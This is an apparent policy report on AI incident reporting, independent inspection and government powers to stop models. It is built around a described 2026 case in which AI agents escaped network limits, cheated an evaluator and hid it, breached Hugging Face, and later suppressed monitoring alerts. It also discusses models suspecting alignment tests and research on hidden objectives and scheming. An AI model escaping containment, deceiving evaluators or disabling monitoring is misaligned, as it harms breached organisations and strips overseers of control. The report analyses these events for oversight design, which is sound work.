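Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction) got past restrictions on their network access during OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations. They communicated across tests that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps.

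Engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack days later. The complaint describes an intrusion by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) and published a longer report in August.

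The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established by the UN General Assembly, devoted its first thematic brief to the episode. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who summarise the brief, quote its conclusion that people's success in stopping this incident is no assurance that they can keep control of more capable systems.

California nonetheless said that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident shows why. It covers:

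- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually happened;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.

OpenAI plainly lost control, but nobody was hurt. The deception clause comes closest to applying because it requires no injury, but the behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that the first condition was not met because the agents were in security evaluations, although a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer. A state official who read the clause broadly might have reached the opposite conclusion.

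The other rules give different results:

| Rule | Would it have required a report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, according to the state | 15 days after discovery, if it had applied |
| New York RAISE Act | No, because it was not yet in force; its definition also generally depends on actual harm | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, because it still awaited signature in June; its definition has a similar limit | 72 hours |
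| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Uncertain, because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not put on the European market | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the code |
| June 2026 federal draft | Probably, because it did not require actual harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if life was in imminent danger |

Even under a broader definition, a report could come too late to be useful, because these deadlines run from discovery. Had the federal draft been law, and had OpenAI "discovered" the incident when its engineers noticed odd traffic in May, it would have had to report by mid-June at the latest, well before the attack on Hugging Face. If discovery instead meant understanding the traffic, which happened in July, the deadline would have fallen in late July or early August. OpenAI had announced the incident by 21 July anyway, so the report would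 have given the public almost no new information. A developer that fails to understand its own systems therefore gets more time to report. A duty to investigate and log unexplained behaviour within a few days would address this better than a shorter reporting deadline.

According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), an OpenAI agent breached a government health-data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. No death or injury is known, so SB 53's definition would probably not have covered this incident either. Even a report to California might not have reached the Australian government. The Act lets the state pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the US federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from public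 records requests.

Few countries have their own arrangements to fill the gap. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Sharing risk information across borders was also among the clearest weaknesses.

### Does publication change what developers do?

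The best evidence that disclosure helps other developers find similar faults comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's disclosure of its incident led Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Aviation safety depends on this kind of learning. But no disclosure law required OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI probably couldn't have kept the attack secret for long because Hugging Face already knew about it.

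OpenAI also changed its behaviour. It said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring. In August it asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), although it had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Publication probably explains little of this. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another firm, which gave it plenty of reasons to improve its security, and California opened a formal investigation soon afterwards.

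On the other side, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, about a third, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The larger figure emerged from an investigation in which the state had subpoenaed OpenAI, as the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced. OpenAI says it has been transparent about the problem and that every major AI laboratory has identified it. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish the remaining incidents, since developers report even critical incidents to the state in confidence.

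In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This suggests that the July disclosure had not fixed the underlying weakness, though outsiders know about the later failures only because OpenAI disclosed them too. The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of safety because a developer that publishes more can look worse than one that publishes nothing.

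Disclosure can also make conduct worse. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. SB 53 creates a similar incentive because developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that assesses this risk less thoroughly will have less to report. Developers must also describe their assessments in a published framework, but this limits the problem only partly because they write the framework themselves.

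Publication seems to help outsiders hold a company to what it has said, and it can alert other developers to a danger. There is much less evidence that it leads developers to take less risk when doing so is expensive. Anthropic publicly dropped its pause commitment, and OpenAI ran dangerous tests with inadequate monitoring while SB 53 was in force.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but this probably won't show whether reporting duties bind developers. If the summary lists very few incidents, the legal definition is most likely too narrow, since one company alone had 80 or more. A better test would be to let auditors sample developers' raw logs from before and after a reporting duty began. They could measure what share of incidents each company noticed by itself, how long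 it took to understand them, and how many it left out of its reports. Even this comparison would be rough, because there are only about five American frontier developers and many other things are changing at once.

Companies' internal emails and meeting notes would also help, because they should show whether staff delayed a test or strengthened a safeguard to avoid having to report an embarrassing result. California's lawsuit may bring some of those records from OpenAI into court.

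## Who should inspect the models and the companies?

California learned of many of OpenAI's incidents only after it opened an investigation. An inspector with regular access might have found them months earlier. American lawmakers are considering three kinds of inspector: an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays, a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), and government evaluators who test the models themselves. The table's descriptions of the auditor and the IVO are based on the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, and its description of the government evaluators is based on Hashim and colleagues' account of the SAFE AI Act.

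| | Auditor the developer chooses | Licensed IVO | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Records, staff and systems needed for a yearly check | The same, on request throughout the year | A standing place inside the company, with tests before internal or public use |
| Independence | Weak, because the developer can hire someone else next year | Mixed, because its licence comes from government and its clients are developers | No fees from developers, but exposed to political pressure |
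| Expertise | Must show competence and experience with frontier safety specialists | Must have its methods and staff approved; can pay private-sector salaries | Lower pay, but access to classified knowledge |
| Power in a disagreement | Describes the developer's failings in a report | Recommends corrections, and must refer an imminent danger to government | Government sets the standard and can block the model |

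The auditor has the narrowest job, and a developer with a weak safety framework could pass every year by following it. The July text bars the developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. Anthropic's draft bill has a similar rule, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill's evaluators would also assess the models, but would only have to register with the Commerce Department.

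Massachusetts may act before Congress. In July 2026, its Senate voted to require that independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The state House's version of the bill has no such requirement, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, as Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

### How the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work

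Rep. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act still relies on IVOs. The rules below come from the July text, and some may change before Congress votes.

1. An applicant submits a plan for testing developers' safeguards, getting faults corrected and keeping its methods current. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, may license it only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.
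2. Each very large developer retains a licensed IVO.
3. The IVO can ask at any time for unredacted records and for access to staff and systems. The developer may impose narrow security rules, and the IVO must disclose any material limit on what it could see.
4. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously, so the developer can't soften a draft before government sees it. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplement.
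5. If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

The IVO has much less power when a danger is serious but not imminent. If it considers a developer's safeguards against biological misuse too weak, for example, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO has another seven to give an opinion on it. Commerce receives both. A developer that doesn't reply faces fines of up to $1 million a day, but the July text doesn't itself penalise one that replies on time and declines the advice. Commerce could close this gap, because the bill directs it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

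An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had already identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. That gives a verifier a reason to put its doubts in writing. But the victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, not for carelessness, and they would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence.

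The scheme would also start slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and once it issued the first licence, developers would have up to a year to retain an IVO. Even if Commerce issued that licence on the day the rules appeared, inspections might not begin for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues criticise the SAFE AI Act for the same delay. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and what threatens their independence. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law, possibly before any IVO had inspected a developer.

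Much depends on the office that grants the licences. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July text for creating this office in a single line among the definitions, although the office would have to write the rules and supervise the IVOs.

It is also unclear who would apply. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no private assurance market exists yet, so government should inspect at first and gradually hand the work over to approved firms. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting the FRONTIER Act, argues instead that licensing would attract the money and talent to invent good tests, which don't exist yet either. The best independent work now comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that rely on whatever access they can negotiate.

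Both could be right, since a guaranteed market would probably bring in new firms, but not by next year. ARI's order seems safer because there are only about five leading developers to cover, provided Congress pays for enough government inspectors.

### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work inside the developers, so they could test a model before the company began using it internally. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Testing at that stage would have been too late for the incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped during training and internal evaluations.

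An embedded evaluator can also notice things that no scheduled test would measure. OpenAI's engineers noticed odd traffic in May, and someone with employee-level access to the logs and no stake in the release schedule might have pressed them about it much sooner, but only if that person had the skill to see that it mattered.

One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants and limits how many years they stay, so that they don't become too close to the staff. Bank supervision shows the danger of such closeness. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine how it supervised banks. Beim found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks they worked alongside, and one employee told him that capture set in within three weeks. So even inspectors on a public salary can end up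 protecting the company they inspect. Rotation would help, but each new evaluator would need time to learn a developer's systems.

### What the public testing bodies can do now

CAISI tests models for security weaknesses and for dangerous abilities such as hacking, mostly under voluntary agreements. It can't demand a model for testing or block its release. It also lacks a firm basis in statute. The June 2026 discussion draft by Reps. Obernolte and Trahan would have provided one, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million in the January 2026 spending law. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing.

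The UK AI Security Institute is much better funded. By its own account, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to large government computers. But it too relies on developers' consent.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act it can require a provider to give it access to a general-purpose model, appoint outside experts to evaluate the model, and fine a provider that refuses. It also receives reports of serious incidents, which are valuable, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, because they alert regulators to dangers they would not otherwise know about. The office had about 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on safety, and that year it sought contractors for roughly €9 million of technical help with testing. The British institute therefore has more testers than the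 office but less power, and the United States, where most of the developers are based, has comparatively little of either.

All three must compete with the developers for staff. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for AI companies, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An IVO could offer better pay than government, but it would recruit from the same small group. Government has some advantages that money can't buy, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing, and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Someone judging whether a model's answers would help build a weapon needs to know how weapons work, and much of that knowledge is secret.

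### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which made heavily polluting plants hire a private auditor every year. The auditors needed the state regulator's approval, but each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants, left 240 under the old rules, and moved a randomly chosen 233 to new ones for two years. Under the new rules:

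- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- other technicians measured some of the same chimneys and pipes again, to check the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better people.

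Most of Gujarat's auditors gave false reports even though they had official approval. The FRONTIER Act's licence would be much more demanding, but the developer would still choose its IVO. The ban on fees that depend on results wouldn't remove the problem, because an auditor on a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract over an unfavourable report.

The experiment has limits as a guide to AI. Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from random assignment alone. Chimney measurements are also easier to check than judgments about AI safeguards, because a second technician can measure the same chimney and show that the first one lied. Two honest verifiers could disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, which makes a dishonest verdict easier to defend.

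*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) describes an experiment in Gujarat that doubled the rate at which government inspectors visited a random group of industrial plants. Compliance with pollution rules rose only slightly, apparently because the regulator was already using its own judgement to find the worst polluters, while the extra visits went to plants at random.

Credit ratings are a larger but messier example. Before 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The fees were only part of the reason, because the agencies' models also assumed that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country at once. An honest agency using the same models would have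 made many of the same mistakes.

An older case better isolates the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings until 1974, when Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers and the gap disappeared.

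This probably applies to IVOs too, since they would also be paid for judgements about rare events by the companies they assess. The problem is worse for AI because a bond issuer was one customer among thousands, while an IVO might have only one or two clients and could go out of business if it lost one.

In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, information mattered more than fees. The FAA let selected Boeing employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the new flight-control software activated by mistake in a simulator, and found the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

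Those inspectors were on the company's payroll, so they were more like a developer's internal safety team than an IVO, and the case is weak evidence against licensed outsiders. But it shows that a regulator can lose track of a design when it relies on the company to decide which facts to pass on, and the same could happen to an IVO. The July text lets an IVO ask for anything reasonably necessary, but an IVO that doesn't know about a failed test won't ask for the results.

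### What outside reviewers have found

Outsiders with good access find faults that developers missed. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems* (2025), OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could combine them with another method to take control of the session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Such a flaw is easy to fix, and it is easy to agree about because the tester can demonstrate the attack.

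Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, thought this was probably right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, October 2026). It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

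That kind of agreement is much less reassuring. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, each more capable model weakens the case for low risk, and Anthropic released one in November. An auditor who only had to judge whether the claim "low risk" was right would have agreed with it and missed most of what METR said.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than someone reading only the public documents would conclude. METR's policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations avoids the problem of fees, but Anthropic could still have refused it access or ignored its criticisms.

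Access after an incident can be worse. In *Send Them In*, Leicht complains that evaluators a developer had invited to investigate got only six days, and then had to explain publicly how much they had not been allowed to do. An IVO with a statutory right to records could have continued to request them.

### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model may suspect it is being tested, a problem that better access and more independent funding won't solve. An alignment evaluation gives a model an opportunity to misbehave, such as a chance to disable its own monitoring, and records what it does. When the institute gave such tests to a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

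The model may not have been sure that it was being tested, and it may have behaved as it would have anyway. But there is some evidence that suspecting a test changes what models do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) altered the written reasoning of OpenAI models to add or remove thoughts about being tested. The models covertly broke rules more often when those thoughts were absent.

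An example with invented numbers shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, inspectors will see misbehaviour in 4% × 10%, or 0.4%, of them. If it suspects one in only 10% of its ordinary work, it will misbehave in 90% × 10%, or 9%, of that work. Even honest inspectors would then underestimate its misbehaviour by a factor of more than twenty. But if the model also suspected a test in almost all of its ordinary work, it would behave well there too, so the British figure is hard to interpret without a matching one for ordinary use.

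This weakens all three kinds of inspection, because a developer's auditor, an IVO and a government evaluator would all see the same good behaviour. Volkswagen exploited the same weakness by selling diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose this by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

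The equivalent for AI is to examine what a model does in real work, using logs from inside the company and, with privacy protections, from customers. An IVO or embedded evaluator could do this much more easily than a body that borrows a model for a few weeks before release. But this catches misbehaviour only after it has begun. An inspector who must approve a model before it is used has no such logs, and would have to make the tests more realistic or look for signs of suspicion in the model's internal computations. Neither method is yet reliable enough to support an approval by itself.

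### Ways to compare the inspectors

Researchers could identify careless inspectors by training models with hidden defects, mixing them with ordinary models and sending them to different inspectors. This would be faster and less harmful than waiting for disasters. If careful inspectors find 80% of the defects and careless ones find 50%, then in a test with 40 defects per group, the careful group will find about 32 and the careless group about 20. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

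Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a small trial of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave it to four teams that didn't know the aim. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and it failed. Four teams are too few to measure the value of access precisely, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Still, government could use the method to test applicants for an IVO licence before they inspect a real developer.

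Repeat tests by CAISI would show whether inspectors stay careful afterwards, as long as CAISI chose the models at random and didn't tell the verifiers which ones. The July text already lets the Under Secretary order a fresh assessment to reproduce earlier findings, so Commerce might only need to choose some cases at random. The second Gujarat experiment suggests Commerce should also leave some inspectors free to follow their suspicions, because random visits, though useful for checking inspectors, are poor at finding the worst offenders.

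Congress considered random assignment in 2010, when the Senate voted to have a board choose which agency would rate certain securities. The final law only required a study of the idea, and regulators never adopted it. A Gujarat-style comparison between companies would be too small to be informative, because there are only about five developers. But each developer releases several models a year, so Commerce could compare releases instead. It could let developers choose the verifier for half of them, assign one for the other half, and have CAISI repeat the tests on both. If the verifiers that developers chose missed many more faults than the assigned ones, that would be strong evidence for taking the choice away from developers. If the assigned verifiers did as well as government staff on the same models, the case for public inspectors would depend mainly on their classified knowledge and on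 what they can do when a developer ignores them.

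## Who may stop a model, and by what procedure?

An inspector's finding has little effect unless somebody can act on it. Congress has not yet passed a law that lets the government stop a dangerous model, so officials improvised when they acted against models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026.

### What the government did in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It requires the director of the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security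 Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

The scheme has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer could decline to take part, or that the review could be too short to find the danger. Because the NSA's test measures hacking ability, a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify for review.

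On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The company described the flaw as narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

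Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June by letting selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He withdrew it for both models on 30 June, when it had lasted 18 days, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the day Lutnick eased the restriction, but only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

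The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design a permanent framework for such reviews. They reportedly finished in early August, but the White House kept the framework secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August, and that nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen them. De Mooy also notes reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

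### Voluntary in law, less so in practice

The White House says participation is voluntary. However, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report in which two unnamed people said the administration was dictating which organisations could use the restricted models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

Two unnamed sources are thin evidence, but OpenAI's public statements are consistent with their account. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had been planning open access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and took the request as a threat. The White House's description is legally accurate, since OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but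 it poorly describes the choice OpenAI faced.

By December the practice seemed to have become something like licensing. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

### The legal basis for each act

The executive order relies on the president's authority over federal agencies. It tells officials what to offer developers, and one clause states that the order does not authorise any mandatory licence. The request to OpenAI had no legal force. Only the letter to Anthropic claimed the power to compel, and the legal basis for that claim is doubtful.

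Commerce often uses such letters, which privately inform one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that it has done so fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Commerce's argument seems to run as follows:

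1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
2. A regulation lets it demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.
3. Letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as exporting it.
4. So Anthropic needed a licence before any foreigner used either model.

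The second step supports a restriction on a few countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking skills, but finds no precedent for such a broad requirement.

The third step is weaker still. People who use Fable 5 send questions and get answers, but never see the model's weights or code. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that Commerce doesn't already have that power.

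Commerce's best reply is probably that remote access can transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a similar case. Under the export rules, showing a foreigner the runnable version of a program doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

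Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the restriction a week later, and courts usually decline to rule on an order that no longer binds anyone. The government could therefore use the same legal theory again without a judge having approved it.

### Five ways to write the power into law

The table compares the main proposals. The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act sets out its procedure in detail. The entries for the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts rely on accounts by the bills' sponsors and by Hashim and colleagues, and on some inferences from the kind of power each bill would create. Anthropic's draft is the one Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent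 catastrophic risk.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the bill in the last row, which Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) introduced in July.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Who must prove what | How long a stop lasts | Review | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act: approval before release | Any release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | In effect, the developer must show that the model deserves approval | Until the regulator approves | Presumably the courts' usual review of agency decisions | Release without approval would be illegal |
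| SAFE AI Act: government standards | Failure to meet a standard, or a "serious and immediate danger" | New Commerce regulator, or the Secretary in an emergency | The developer must show that it meets the standard; government would probably have to show an emergency | Probably until the developer fixes the problem | Sponsors promise "due process" | Civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | Government must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Hearing inside the department, then a federal court | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |
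| Anthropic's draft: court order | Imminent catastrophic risk | A federal judge | Government must prove the risk | As long as the court orders | Presumably an appeal | Presumably contempt of court |
| Lieu and Moran's bill: shutdown order | An emergency, such as loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | Presumably, government must show that the emergency qualifies | No limit in Roll Call's account | Presumably the courts' usual review | Up to $20 million a day |

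Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays unreleased if officials do nothing. Under the other four, a model generally keeps running until somebody acts.

Lieu and Moran's bill would also require covered companies to build the means to cut off users and shut a model down completely. Companies that didn't could face fines of up to $2 million a day. The bill would generally apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

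The FRONTIER Act's trigger, an "imminent catastrophic risk", is broader than it sounds. The July text defines the term as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be "foreseeable and material". Taken literally, the definition covers a present risk of a disaster that could be years away. A Secretary could use that wording against almost any model that might one day help someone build a weapon.

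*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes another limit on the trigger: developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, but the government could act only on very large dangers. If a model broke into a hospital's network and could do $50 million of damage, Commerce would receive a report but would have no emergency power to stop the model.

One clause responds directly to the events of June 2026. It would make this section of the Act the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to declare any other such restriction unenforceable. But the clause covers only restrictions based at least substantially on that kind of risk. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, so a future Secretary might send the same letter and argue that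 the clause didn't apply. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply to restrictions on models regardless of which law an official uses, which would cover a letter like Lutnick's.

### One case, day by day

Suppose a company has used a new model internally for a month to write code and run experiments, and doesn't plan to release it yet. On day 0 an outside inspector examines the logs and concludes that the model is probing for ways around its network restrictions. She thinks it may soon attack outside systems and cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company thinks she has misread a harmless bug.

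Under the July FRONTIER Act, with the inspector working for the company's IVO, the case could run like this:

- **Day 0.** The IVO decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The model keeps running.
- **Day 3.** The IVO's deadline for telling the Secretary of Commerce arrives. The Secretary has no deadline for responding.
- **Day 4.** The Secretary decides that the danger is too urgent for advance notice and serves a provisional order suspending internal use. It takes effect at once.
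- **Day 7.** By now Congress must have a copy of the order and the Secretary's preliminary reasons.
- **Day 14.** This is the company's last chance to request an expedited hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the evidence behind the order and show that it is adequate.
- **Day 44.** If the company waited until day 14, the Secretary must decide by now.
- **Day 49.** The provisional order expires, 45 days after it took effect. To keep the model off, the Secretary must have issued a final order with written findings.
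- **Day 139.** A final order issued on day 49 expires after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on the basis of a new finding.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so an IVO that used its full 72 hours could refer a similar attack after it had ended. The 72-hour deadline applies only once the IVO has determined that the risk is imminent, so an inspector who merely suspects it might spend another week gathering evidence. Congress could require an automatic pause of a few days after a referral, but then a private inspector could stop a company's work without any official's agreement.

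No court may review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the company requests a hearing on day 4, it should get a decision by day 34. If the Secretary then issues no final order, the provisional one lapses within a week, and no court ever considers whether it was lawful. A Secretary could use this to suspend a model for several weeks around a competitor's launch. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but an updated model might supply new facts.

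The MONITOR Act's licensing requirement wouldn't help in this case, because the company hasn't asked to release anything. The regulator would have to rely on the bill's separate power to block dangerous models, which would work only if it covered internal use. Once the company applied for release, the danger of abuse would be much greater, because an official could delay the model by not answering the application.

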